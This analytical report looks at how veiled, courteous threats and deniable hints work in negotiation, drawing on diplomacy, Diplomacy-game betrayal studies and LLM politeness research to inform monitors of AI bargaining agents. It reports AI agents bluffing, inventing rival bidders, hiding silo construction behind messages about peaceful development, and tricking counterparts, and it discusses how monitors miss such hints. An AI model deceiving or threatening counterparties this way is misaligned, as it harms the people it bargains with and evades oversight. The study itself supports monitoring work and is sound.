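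An experiment suggests that the difference matters a good deal in practice. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants decided whether to attempt a joint venture that would pay off only if their partner attempted it too. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% tried to cooperate when they learned the payoffs privately (private knowledge), 50% when a messenger informed both partners (shared knowledge) and 85% when the payoffs came from a loudspeaker that both could hear (common knowledge).

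An open threat makes the buyer's intention common knowledge, so the seller must give in or refuse, and each side knows that the other is keeping track of who gives in. After a hint, the seller can come down to $102 "as a gesture", and both can carry on as if there had been no threat. Even if the seller is almost sure what the buyer meant, it may be less sure that the buyer knows it understood, and even less sure that the buyer thinks the seller is aware of that.

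Lee and Pinker found signs that people treat plain speech as a separate category. They asked 31 students how certain an officer would be that a driver was offering him a bribe. For the open offer, all but one answered 100%. For a thinly disguised offer, the most common answer was 99%. Lee and Pinker argue that this one-point difference matters socially, even though it would hardly change anyone's guess about what the driver wanted, because as long as another reading is possible, however unlikely, neither person has to treat the relationship as having changed.

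Lee and Pinker wrongly predicted that a hint would lose force as people passed it on, leaving someone who only heard about it less sure of its meaning than the person who received it. In a story about a man who invites a woman up to his room, the students thought that the friend she told afterwards would be more certain of his motives than she was. Lee and Pinker suggest that being there may have clouded her judgement, but they leave the explanation open. This is a small warning for overseers who rely on a summary of a negotiation, since they may be more confident about a hint than the agent that received it had reason to be.

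It isn't clear how much of this applies to agents. Fines, lost orders and written records affect a company the same way whether a person or an agent writes its messages. Embarrassment affects only the people who might read them. An agent may also hint simply because it learned to write from people who do. Lee and Pinker note that the driver needn't know why his wording makes sense. A monitor can therefore use their theory to work out when hinting would be profitable, but not to show that a particular agent hinted for that reason.

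### Why a transparent denial still works

MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* gives the example of Brad, an employee whose indiscretion has helped a competitor. At the next meeting, his colleague Linda looks hard at him and says, "I know that no one would ever dream of leaking information." Everyone understands the accusation. If Brad objects, Linda can say she was speaking generally. Nobody will believe her, but she will probably get away with it.

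The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou explain such cases by the listener's evidence. On their view, even an unbelievable denial works if it leaves the listener with too little evidence for a particular response. In the first version of their account, they assume that people may act on something only if they know it. Brad may think Linda's denial is very unlikely to be true and still not know that it is false, in which case he shouldn't lodge a complaint against her, or even resent her. Their final version drops this assumption. It says that a speaker has deniability, relative to a listener and an action, if the listener's evidence after her denial would not justify that action.

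This account is useful for reading negotiations because it ties deniability to a particular action. The buyer in the running example may have no deniability when the seller is deciding whether to take a dollar off the price, but plenty when the seller is deciding whether to sue. A monitor that only labels the message "deniable" omits which action the label applies to.

Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, accepts that deniability often works like this but argues there is another kind, which Dinges and Zakkou reject. Sometimes the listener knows what the speaker meant, but a social rule forbids mentioning it. Many workplaces run on what she calls two tracks. Everybody is courteous on the official track, but people may be as hostile as they like on the unofficial one, provided they only hint. Nobody may bring up those hints in the official conversation. If Brad says "I'm hurt that you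 would accuse me", he is the one who has broken the rule. Berstler thinks groups adopt such rules to contain their quarrels. She compares this to the Cold War, in which the two sides fought through proxies and so signalled that they did not intend to go further.

Another of her examples is the open secret. Everyone at a company may know that its laboratory is dumping chemicals in the river, yet nobody brings it up. More proof would not get them to speak, because they are not staying quiet for lack of proof.

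The two accounts predict different outcomes when new evidence arrives. Suppose somebody forwards the seller an internal email in which the buyer's manager calls the polite message "our ultimatum". If the buyer's deniability depended on the seller's uncertainty, the email destroys it. But if it depended on the manners of the trade, the seller may still feel unable to write back "Why are you threatening us?" without looking like the aggressor. Courts can work by similar rules. Berstler points out that American perjury law generally covers only what a witness asserted, so Bronston was safe no matter how sure his listeners were of what he had implied.

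Berstler disagrees with Dinges and Zakkou about whether a listener who lets a denial pass is really in doubt or merely thinks it improper to argue, and experiments have not settled the question. In these studies, people who read about a speaker whose implied answer turned out to be false blamed him more if he had a motive to mislead, and his denial made no clear difference to the blame. Once they learned that the implied answer was false, they were also fairly willing to change their minds about what he had meant, whatever his motives. The studies measure blame and interpretation, so they don't show why a listener lets a denial pass.

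For an overseer, each account is probably right about a different reader. The seller has to keep dealing with the buyer, so it may stay quiet out of tact. A monitor has no such relationship to protect, and these social rules need not bind it unless its designers built them in or it learned them from human writing. Its conclusions should be limited only by the evidence. If a monitor is sure that a message is a threat but treats it leniently because the wording was discreet, someone should check whether the leniency came from caution about the evidence or from learned politeness.

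### Understanding a hint and acting on it

A monitor can therefore fail to act on a hint for two reasons. It may miss the threat, in which case better reading or more background would help. Or it may recognize the threat but lack the evidence to justify a response. Training it to understand language better does little for the second problem, since the honest officer understood the driver from the start.

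The officer held back because an arrest is a drastic step to take in error, and he had no option between an arrest and a ticket. The marketplace has more options. At 85% confidence it can't fairly fine the buyer $10,000, but it can ask the buyer to say outright whether it is making a threat. Answering takes an innocent buyer only a few seconds, so the monitor can ask at 70% or even 50% confidence, below the level at which the seller gives way. The buyer can then no longer move the seller with a hint too weak for the monitor to act on. The seller could ask as well, but Berstler told MIT News that people in its position should become good at answering one hint with another. For example, the seller might mention how much interest it has had in this component lately. That may serve the seller well, but it leaves the monitor with two hints to interpret.

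A monitor should also ask the buyer what it meant before the seller's reply goes through. *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) describes speakers who leave several readings open on purpose, wait to see how the audience responds, and then claim to have meant whichever reading suits them. The buyer can let the threat stand if the seller answers with an anxious offer of $99, or say it was only asking about industry benchmarks if the seller takes offence. If the monitor asks after the seller has replied, the buyer may give whichever explanation is more convenient.

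## How do diplomats read courteous threats, and how often are they right?

A seller that receives an unusual hint has to work out its meaning from scratch. Diplomats try to spare one another that work by using courteous phrases whose meanings have become fairly fixed over the centuries. They learn these phrases, choose them with care and expect their counterparts to recognise them. Some governments eventually open their files, so historians can compare what a ministry wrote with what it was planning.

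### A currency of polite phrases

The British diplomat Harold Nicolson explained diplomats' code in *Diplomacy* (1939). He compared its phrases to paper money, since they sound friendly but each has a set meaning that a trained reader knows.

| What the government writes | What it means, according to Nicolson |
|---|---|
| It "cannot remain indifferent to" a dispute | It will certainly intervene |
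| It views a matter "with concern" or "with grave concern" | It intends to take a strong line |
| It would feel bound "carefully to reconsider" its position | Friendship is about to turn into hostility |
| It feels obliged to make "express reservations" | It will not allow this |
| It will have to consider its own interests, or "claim a free hand" | It is thinking of breaking off relations |
| It would regard an action as "an unfriendly act" | It is threatening war |
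| It "must decline to be responsible for the consequences" | It is about to provoke an incident that will lead to war |
| It asks, with exquisite politeness, for a reply by six o'clock on the 25th | This is an ultimatum |

Nicolson calls these messages warnings, though most of them are threats. The phrase about declining responsibility is especially misleading. Taken literally, it is a warning, because the speaker denies any part in what follows, but by Nicolson's account the speaker is about to start it. A monitor that relied on grammar to tell threats from warnings would misclassify this phrase as a warning.

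The driver who hinted at a bribe hoped that an honest officer would let the remark pass, whereas Nicolson's diplomat wants the other government to understand him perfectly. His polite wording keeps the exchange calm and lets him strengthen his warnings gradually, but it gives him little deniability with anyone who knows the code.

People who don't know the conventions of diplomatic understatement are more likely to misread it, and Nicolson admits that they sometimes include statesmen. A careless minister can make a dispute look graver than it is by using one of the stock phrases without intending the warning it carries. In a real crisis, the public may hear the mild language and decide that the alarmists were exaggerating. Understatement also fails when the writer improvises it. Nicolson remembered a consul-general who reported that a vice-consul in the last stages of delirium tremens did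 not take the care of his health that his doctors would recommend.

Nicolson wrote from experience and did not count how often a government that said it "could not remain indifferent" went on to intervene. Even an ultimatum can threaten something short of war, though some people take the word to mean a declaration of war. When Lord Palmerston sent one to Greece in the Don Pacifico affair, he threatened to seize Greek ships and blockade the coast.

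### China's ladder of warnings

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, Godwin and Miller (2013) compiled dated chronologies of Chinese statements from several crises. They noted who made each statement and how strongly it was worded.

They rank speakers in three parallel columns: leaders, official protests and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. A protest might come from a spokesman at a Foreign Ministry briefing or, at the top, from the Chinese government in its own name. In the newspaper, an editorial outranks a commentator's article. The wording is ranked separately, on a ladder of nine steps. Near the bottom, the adversary is "playing with fire". Higher up, China "cannot stand idly by", then its "forbearance has limits", and later it tells the adversary not to complain that it had no clear warning. The last step is a promise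 to counterattack if attacked. Godwin and Miller point out that Americans have a ladder too, on which "All options are on the table" is stronger than "no option has been taken off the table".

The steps are clearest in the months before China attacked Vietnam. In July 1978, regional officials protested about border incidents. On 7 November the Foreign Ministry told Vietnam not to mistake restraint for weakness, and three days later the *People's Daily* asked in an editorial, "How far will you go?" Its editorial of 25 December contained the line about not complaining later. Chinese troops attacked just under eight weeks after that, on 17 February 1979. Godwin and Miller found that warnings escalated in the same way before the border war with India in October 1962, which followed more than a year of protests.

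They then examined four disputes over Taiwan, in 1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04. China escalated its warnings each time but never attacked, though in 1995–96 it fired missiles into the sea near the island. The warnings were sharpest in 1999, after Taiwan's president described its relationship with the mainland as "state-to-state". Over the next two months, China's highest leaders said the army was ready, and a Communist newspaper in Hong Kong reported an order to mobilise. The warnings subsided after 16 September. By then, a proposal to seat Taiwan in the United Nations had failed, and President Clinton had assured China that American policy had not changed.

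Godwin and Miller don't calculate a success rate, but their list of crises allows a rough estimate. China warned and then fought in four: Korea in 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. It warned and, by their account, held back in five: the American build-up in Vietnam in the 1960s and the four disputes over Taiwan. An analyst who predicted an attack every time would have missed none of the major conflicts on the list but would have been right only four times in nine, which for a monitor is a recall of 100% and a precision of 44%. These figures are weak evidence because the list is short and Godwin and Miller chose the crises knowing how each one ended.

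The precision figure can also understate the analyst's accuracy, because threats are conditional. If Taiwan's leaders backed away from a step towards independence because they feared war, an analyst who took China's threat seriously read it correctly even though no war followed. But the record would look the same if China had been bluffing and Taiwan had changed course for its own reasons. The economist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into deterrence, which tries to prevent an act, and compellence, which tries to bring one about. An NDU Press essay (2021) uses this distinction to study China's border crisis with India in Ladakh. The buyer's polite message is an attempt at compellence, so if it works, the transcript will show the lower price but not whether the buyer would really have left.

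Hindsight makes the ladder of warnings look more precise than it was. Godwin and Miller read the editorial of 25 December 1978 as the sign that China had decided to fight, and they can support this with what Chinese leaders did and said afterwards. Without that later evidence, a reader could hardly have told the editorial apart from the warnings of 1999 by its wording alone. The larger difference was Vietnam's new alliance with the Soviet Union and its invasion of Cambodia.

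The code also changes over time. The newspaper's most authoritative type of article has disappeared, and the byline "Observer", which signalled high authority in the 1960s, went unused for decades before returning in August 1999. More institutions now speak for China abroad. Phrases such as "stand idly by" also often appear in routine commentary, where they carry little weight. Godwin and Miller therefore advise analysts to consider the authority of the source before the wording.

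Hesitating over a threat can lead the other side to escalate. In Godwin and Miller's hypothetical South China Sea crisis, American officials disagree about how to respond, so Washington says nothing, and Beijing takes each silence as a reason to escalate further. A monitor that delays a seller's reply while it checks a suspicious message could likewise lead a buyer to escalate if the buyer doesn't know the reason for the delay.

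### The warning of October 1950

By the end of September 1950, American-led forces had driven the North Korean army back to the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported that Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, had publicly said that his country would not "stand idle" if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour. China had no diplomatic relations with the United States, so Zhou sent a more specific warning through India's ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, on 3 October.

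In the Chinese text of the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops cross the parallel, China cannot sit by and will *guan*. The verb means to take charge of something or concern oneself with it, as a parent might with an unruly child. The Wilson Center's English summary gives this as "take charge of the issue", which could mean sending an army or campaigning at the United Nations.

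Panikkar asked several careful questions, including whether keeping the conflict "localised" meant confining the fighting to the south or stopping it at once. Zhou wanted it to stop at once and foreign troops to leave. But in the published transcript Panikkar never asks what China would do if the Americans crossed. He pointed out that they might cross within 12 hours, while his government would need 18 to act on his telegram. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

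The message had become much plainer by the time Washington passed it on. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies on 5 October that China would send troops into North Korea if US forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The transcript does not explicitly mention sending troops, and a reader has to infer the exemption for South Koreans from Zhou's reference to American soldiers. Someone had correctly resolved the ambiguity along the way. Washington therefore understood the threat but doubted that China would carry it out. Webb asked the embassies for any information about Chinese or Soviet intentions.

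In his memoirs, President Truman gave two reasons for doubting the warning. He thought Panikkar had often taken the Chinese Communists' side, so the warning might be propaganda. The United Nations was also about to vote on a resolution about Korea's future, and the message looked like an attempt to frighten the delegates. Neither reason was foolish, but Washington could learn very little from the second, because a government would have wanted to warn its opponents before the vote whether it meant to fight or was bluffing.

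American troops crossed the parallel within days. The Chinese Foreign Ministry then repeated in public that China could not "stand idly by". According to *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army history *Policy and Direction*, about 80,000 Chinese soldiers entered Korea between 14 October and 1 November without Washington or its commander, General MacArthur, knowing. More than two-thirds of them had been near the border since July. China's president used nearly the same phrase in 1991, when he said that his country would "not sit idly by" if anyone tried to split it, but no attack followed.

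Chinese documents suggest that China may not have had a settled plan for Washington to detect. On 4 October, the day after he saw Panikkar, Zhou (1950) ordered Chinese officers to survey the country around Pyongyang and northwards, which looks like preparation for war. But on 13 October Mao (1950), in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, wrote that he and the Politburo had discussed the question and agreed that sending the army would be advantageous. A note accompanying the telegram says that they were discussing the matter again and decided to go ahead even without Soviet air support. If they were still weighing the decision ten days after the warning, the best available reading on 3 October was that China would probably, but not certainly, intervene.

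### What moved the White House

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) measured which kinds of evidence changed American minds during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. The Soviet Union was trying to push the United States, Britain and France out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. In November 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave them six months to leave. He dropped the ultimatum the following spring and issued another in 1961, shortly before the East Germans built the Berlin Wall.

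A well-known theory predicts that public threats should be more convincing than private ones, because voters and allies punish a leader who backs down in front of them. Katagiri and Min suspected that the theory overlooks noise. Leaders speak in public constantly and to several audiences at once, so a message meant for one government can get lost among messages meant for others. The American service that monitored foreign broadcasts logged more than 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin in those years.

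Katagiri and Min collected over 18,000 declassified documents. State Department telegrams recorded what Soviet officials said in private, the broadcast service's files recorded what they said in public, and White House papers showed how American leaders judged Soviet resolve. They cut the texts into 300-word passages and labelled a sample by hand according to whether each expressed a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House papers, showed that American leaders perceived one. They then trained a statistical model on the words in the labelled passages, used it to label the rest, and tracked the results week by week. To represent actions, they used 91 hostile events reported in the *New York Times*, 81 of which involved military convoys or transports being detained or held up.

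Actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were also more erratic. In a draft from April 2018, Katagiri and Min add that neither kind of statement had much effect compared with costly actions. Messages between negotiating agents are usually private, so they should at least be less noisy than speeches. But the finding also suggests that an experienced reader will check whether the other side has acted, however well worded its hint is.

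This is evidence about what American leaders believed, and they may have been wrong. The draft cites a historian who concluded from Soviet documents that Khrushchev's first ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". Actions are not always clearer than words, either. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put its forces on high alert to show resolve. This baffled the Soviet leadership, and many of its members decided that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

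The method is particularly weak at detecting courteous threats. Katagiri and Min included implicit threats, such as a private Soviet message that "there can be no two opinions" about who owned the land and air around West Berlin, but they looked for them in hostile language, and a model that counts words ignores their order. Such a model would probably have difficulty recognizing the threats of Nicolson's diplomats, who announce an intervention by saying that they cannot remain indifferent. A present-day language model can process the whole sentence, but researchers would still need to test its understanding on passages with known answers.

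### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between signals and indices, which helps explain why some evidence persuades and some doesn't. As Katagiri and Min summarise his definition, a signal is a statement or action meant to influence how the receiver sees the sender. A liar can send a signal as easily as an honest person can. An index is a statement or action that the receiver thinks is tied to what the sender can do or intends to do, so it would be hard or expensive to fake.

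Words and deeds can each be either a signal or an index. Zhou's warning to Panikkar was a signal. His order to survey the roads and mountains of North Korea also consisted entirely of words, but it would have been an index if Washington had intercepted it, because he was instructing his own officers and had no foreign reader in mind. A troop movement can be a signal too. Godwin and Miller found that China often makes its military preparations openly, as part of the message.

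In the component negotiation, the remark about how others approach their sourcing is a signal. If the seller learns from a friend at a rival firm that the buyer asked for a quote on Tuesday, that request is an index. It is good evidence only while the buyer doesn't expect the seller to hear about it. Once buyers know that sellers check, they can request quotes they don't intend to use, and an agent can send fifty such requests with almost no effort.

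Readers also choose which indices to notice. Yarhi-Milo's "selective attention thesis" holds that leaders and intelligence services attend to different things when judging an adversary's intentions. She contrasts it with the view that governments judge those intentions by certain actions, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. A purchasing manager and an automated monitor might likewise disagree about the same buyer because the manager remembers a tense phone call and the monitor has read only the offers.

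### Could agents have a readable code?

Diplomats can read courteous threats, to the extent they can, because they share a code, their governments outlast any single dispute and face consequences for empty threats, and archives eventually reveal what each side intended. AI agents would need similar conditions.

AI agents already have part of a shared code for courteous threats. Models learned from human correspondence, so most will recognise "explore our alternatives" as a hint that the other side may leave. But a foreign ministry scrutinises such a phrase before using it, while a model may produce it as stock wording. That wording may also change with the next version of the model, much as the *People's Daily* dropped some of its formats.

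Unlike an ambassador, an overseer can run the same negotiation thousands of times. Suppose, using invented counts, that it gives a buying agent a real second supplier in 1,000 runs and none in another 1,000. If the agent hints at leaving in 600 of the first group and 450 of the second, a reader who began with even odds should put the chance that the second supplier exists at only 57% (600/1,050). If the counts are 600 and 50, the chance is 92%, and the hint has something like Nicolson's currency value. Such results would hold only for that agent under those instructions. The manufacturer could easily collect them, but the supplier doesn't know the instructions.

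Katagiri and Min cite research arguing that leaders can have something to lose even when they make threats in private, because they value a reputation for honesty. A bargaining agent has more difficulty building such a reputation, since it may start each negotiation with no memory of the last one, and the seller may not know which model it is facing. The company behind the agent could still acquire a reputation. But if the manufacturer's agents bluff fifty suppliers once each, every supplier sees a single ambiguous message, and none can see the pattern unless they share their experiences. An agent that buys from the same few firms for years is in a position much closer to a government's.

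A government spends money when it mobilises troops and embarrasses itself when it retreats in public. An AI agent that invents a rival bidder does neither. The manufacturer it represents may eventually lose a supplier or face a lawsuit, but that will restrain the agent only if its designers or instructions make it take the company's losses into account.

Records of negotiations between AI agents could be available much sooner than government archives. The United States released some of its most sensitive Berlin papers only in 2011. Kraus's *Zhou Enlai and China's Response to the Korean War* describes a steady flow of official Chinese documents since the late 1980s, but the first volumes of Zhou's manuscripts from the relevant years appeared only in 2008, 58 years after he spoke to Panikkar. A company can save its agent's instructions, price limit, list of other suppliers and subsequent orders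 on the day of the deal. But it can also withhold these records from the supplier or delete them, so outside readers would still depend on its cooperation. Researchers can avoid that problem by studying games with complete records, such as Diplomacy, in which players soon reveal whether they meant what they said.

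## Does tone reveal what a negotiator plans to do?

The board game Diplomacy lets researchers compare what negotiators say with what they then do. Seven players each command a European power from 1901 onwards. They talk, mostly in private pairs, and then submit written orders that all take effect at once, with no dice involved. A player can order an army to support someone else's attack, and hardly anyone gets far without an ally. But the most prestigious result is to win alone, so allies have a reason to turn on each other eventually. Because the orders are on record, researchers can look for signs of an attack in the tone of the last friendly messages before it.

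### How betrayers write

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, collected 249 games from two websites, with 145,000 messages between players. They treated two players as friends if each had supported the other and the friendship had lasted at least three seasons. A season is a round of the game and takes about nine days online. A betrayal occurred when a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was whoever committed the first.

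New friendships were more likely to end than old ones, with a 35% chance at two seasons and 23% at ten or more. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Niculae and colleagues matched each betrayal with the lasting friendship closest to it in length and in how far the game had advanced. They also used only messages sent before the last act of friendship, when the victim was still cooperating.

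In one of their examples, Germany proposes a joint campaign and Austria answers, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through." Austria then invades Germany. The reply is cheerful and adds nothing to the plan, which was typical of betrayers. They wrote more positive sentences than comparable players in lasting friendships. They also used fewer words about the future, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did, perhaps because they knew there was no joint future to plan. Players in friendships that ended in betrayal also tended to send unequal numbers of messages, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger than for any difference in politeness.

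Niculae and colleagues then trained a statistical model to judge from such features, season by season, whether a friendship would end in betrayal. It was right 57% of the time. Always guessing that the friendship would last would have been right 52% of the time, because 712 of the 1,375 seasons came from lasting friendships.

By a rough calculation, a player would learn more about the risk of betrayal from the age of a friendship than from this model's reading of the messages. If the model errs equally often in both directions, it gives a warning 57 times in 100 before a betrayal and 43 times in 100 in a lasting friendship, so a warning is about 1.33 times as likely when a betrayal is coming. For a friendship two seasons old, a warning raises the estimated chance of betrayal from 35% to about 42%. Learning that a friendship is two seasons old rather than ten raises it from 23% to 35%.

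Niculae and colleagues say that their model did better than the players, who failed to see the attacks coming, but this comparison may understate how well people notice signs of betrayal. Nobody asked the players for a prediction. They score at chance because the researchers built the data so that every victim was still acting as a friend shortly before the attack, as was everyone in a lasting friendship. A victim may have had strong suspicions but no better ally, and a player who saw an attack coming and struck first would appear in the data as the betrayer. The data therefore lack many of the betrayals with obvious signs.

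Over the friendship as a whole, the future betrayer was slightly more polite than the victim, though a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eleven. As the attack approached, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite, until the victim was the more polite of the two. An average over the whole friendship mixes these two phases, so politeness did little to show whether a betrayal would happen, though it helped to show when one was near. Niculae and colleagues suggest two explanations. The betrayer may have planned the attack long before and used politeness as cover, or the victim's blunt requests may have made the alliance less attractive and so helped to cause the betrayal.

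Betrayers became less polite but more positive, which the software measured separately. Its positivity score reflected how favourable the sentences sounded, and its politeness score rose with wording such as "I wonder if you shouldn't try to support Italy". A player who switches from that to "Great, go ahead!" will probably score higher on positivity and lower on politeness. A reader expecting the other side to turn cold could easily miss this change.

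Niculae and colleagues also found only weak signs of when a betrayal would come. They used a second model to identify the season just before the last friendly act. Such seasons made up 14% of all seasons in the friendships that ended in betrayal. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.31, while flagging every season would have scored about 0.25. Of the false alarms, 39% were only early, falling within two seasons of the last friendly act.

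A betrayal in this data is an attack, and the researchers had to infer from it what the attacker had been hiding in earlier messages. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) avoided that inference by having players in twelve games label their own messages as truthful or not when they sent them. Recipients recorded whether they believed each message. A model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power on the board spotted the lies nearly as well as the recipients did.

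The lies that matter most are rare. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which reuses these games, sorts lies into categories, and those it calls deceptive moves make up fewer than 1.7% of all messages. Lies of every kind are more common, with 80 in a test sample of 1,000 messages. A cue as strong as the alarm described above would raise the chance that a message is a deceptive move from 1.7% to about 2.2%. Players who lie also say a lot that is true, in much the same tone.

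### Where a model's manners come from

A person's tone is at least partly a response to the occasion. A language model's tone also depends on the text it learned from, the kinds of answers its developers rewarded in later training, and any style instructions from its operator. An observer may therefore mistake courtesy that comes from the model's training for a response to the bargaining.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and models to reply to someone who wants an opinion on a presentation they gave, a song they wrote or something similar. The replier's real opinion is between zero and three hearts, and the replier wants to be informative, kind or both, or has no stated goal. Zhao and Hawkins collected replies from 156 people and three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Another 156 people compared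 human and model replies, and preferred the model's in 66% of trials.

Both people and models offered more compliments and other positive politeness when the performance was better. But people used less negative politeness, which includes hedging and indirectness, when they had something nice to say, while the models kept using it. Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners may take hedged praise as weaker than the speaker meant. They suspect, but did not test, that training against harmful answers has taught models to avoid imposing on anybody.

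The same habit could mislead a seller. If a human buyer writes "Might $96 perhaps be workable?", the hedges suggest that the buyer is unsure of the figure or reluctant to press it. A model may hedge out of habit, in which case the wording isn't evidence of doubt or reluctance, or even of a decision to be vague.

Models also differ from one another. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and Hawkins had models choose replies from a list. Without a goal, GPT-4o made almost the same choices as when it was told to be informative, while Llama 3.3's choices were closest to those it made when told to be both informative and kind. A seller who had learned to interpret one of these models would misjudge the other. Since the tasks were about feedback, neither result shows how the models would word a counteroffer.

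In some settings, models are hardly polite. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which two hidden werewolves try to stop the other players from voting them out. The agents all ran on one DeepSeek model. In 30 games, 88% of the remarks that could threaten someone's face, such as accusations, disagreements and recommendations, were unsoftened. Only 2% used negative politeness (hedging, for example), the strategy that Zhao and Hawkins found models overusing.

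Li and colleagues labelled 3% of the remarks as off-record and regard this as a minimum, because their labelling software had found only one of the 14 off-record remarks in Zhao and Hawkins's data. The people who labelled those 14 remarks knew the speaker's private rating, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism when it came with zero hearts. The software had only the words, as a monitor usually does.

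A negotiator's tone can depend as much on the model as on the setting. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, matched 15 models in pairs in a simple war game and searched the first three turns for phrases such as "good luck" and "may the best strategist win". Gemini Flash 3.5 used one in 63% of its opening messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used none in 27 messages and instead reported on its scouting and economy. The prompt described the rules but not how to address opponents. A player who read hostility into Claude's opening, or goodwill into Gemini's, would have mistaken the developer's style for the model's intent.

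### Why warmth is a poor sign of softness

A seller might still expect a friendly agent to be easier to bargain with. The MIT competition is the best test of this, because its entrants wrote their agents' instructions and so decided how friendly the agents would be.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 120,000 of the competition's negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and over a rental contract and a job offer, where they could concede on one issue to gain on another.

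Warm agents reached agreement more often, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. Warm agents also earned more points overall in negotiations with several issues. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. An agent can earn less per deal and still earn more overall if it makes enough extra deals. For example, a hypothetical warm agent that reaches a deal in 80 of 100 negotiations and earns 45 points from each deal collects 3,600 points, while a cold agent that reaches 60 deals and earns 55 points from each collects 3,300.

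Sellers who reached a deal with a warm buyer kept a little more of the value on average, which is some evidence that warmth signals softness. But part of the gap may come from which negotiations ended in a deal. A cold buyer may reach agreement mainly with sellers that give in easily, and the average leaves out its failures with stubborn ones. A warm buyer that also closes deals with stubborn sellers will have more deals in which it gained little, even if it was no softer with the other sellers.

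Entrants could also combine warmth with hard bargaining. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the two traits as independent, so an agent can be high on both, and the best all-round performer did something close to this. Its instructions had it work through its goals, its acceptable prices and its counterpart's likely priorities before making an offer. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and did better than 93% of the agents at claiming value for itself, yet its counterparts' ratings put it in the 97th percentile. A counterpart that used this agent's pleasantness to predict how hard it would bargain would have badly misjudged it.

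An unpleasant impression was sometimes accurate. The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by tricking its counterparts into revealing their positions, and their ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the field. But a designer who cared about ratings could have hidden this better, because warm wording is easy to add. In the transcripts, agents with warmer instructions tended to thank their counterparts more often (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match), and a designer can ask for thanks in a single line without changing the agent's price limit.

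Nothing in the results of Ricci's war game suggests that courteous models were easier to beat, which is a little more evidence against reading courtesy as weakness. Across the 15 models, those that opened courteously tended to score slightly better, but with so few models, a link that strong would appear by chance about one time in five. Ricci treats courtesy as a style that happens to accompany good play.

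How much warmth helps also depends on who needs the deal. Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, as saying that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful. A manufacturer that buys 90% of a small supplier's output could therefore let its agent be curt without losing anything. The agent's tone would then mostly reflect the balance of power, which the supplier already knew.

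### What agents write when they have something to hide

Tone would still be useful if agents that were bluffing or concealing something wrote differently from those that weren't. Ricci's game makes it possible to check this because the record contains both the messages and the positions. Each side tries to destroy the other's base, usually with a nuclear missile, which requires a silo and a stock of uranium. Neither side can see how much uranium the other has. The agents may send one free, non-binding message a turn.

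Of the 168 messages that eventual losers sent in the last four turns, 47 (28%) contained a threat or a boast, such as "surrender or be crushed". Eventual winners also sent 168 messages in those turns, and 46 (27%) contained one. An opponent therefore could not have used the threats and boasts to tell who was ahead.

The losers' boasts may have been sincere, so the evidence doesn't establish Ricci's description of them as bluffs and as deception that arose without any instruction to deceive. Ricci explains that losers rarely conceded because launches are secret until the missile lands, so they did not know they had lost. An agent that doesn't know it is losing may also believe its own boasts. To call a message a bluff, a reader would need to know what the agent believed about its position, as well as what the position was.

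The counting method is also crude. Ricci's software searched each message for strings of letters from a fixed list, which includes "you will" and "roll". "I hope you will accept peace" would count as a threat, and so would any message containing "controlled". The software misses threats that avoid the listed strings, and Ricci acknowledges that it undercounts indirect phrasing. The component buyer's remark about how others have approached their sourcing contains nothing on the list, so the software would not have counted it.

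Omissions are a more promising sign of an agent's plans. When an agent built a silo, its message mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time, and 36% of the time it sent something placid or economic instead, such as "peaceful development continues". Agents announced what they were doing in 41% of the turns in which they produced tanks and 22% of those in which they attacked. They were most open about launching the missile, which they announced 48% of the time, although by then they often had little else to report.

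Ricci is careful about this result. An agent had several things to do each turn and didn't have to send a message, so it may have left out the silo for no particular reason. The comparison with tanks makes concealment more plausible because building a tank is just as routine. But the matches were few, each was a single run, and they were unevenly spread, with one model playing three and another fifteen. In any case, an opponent could not have used the sign during the game, because a message about peaceful development looks the same whether or not the sender has a silo. The opponent had to send a scout to find out.

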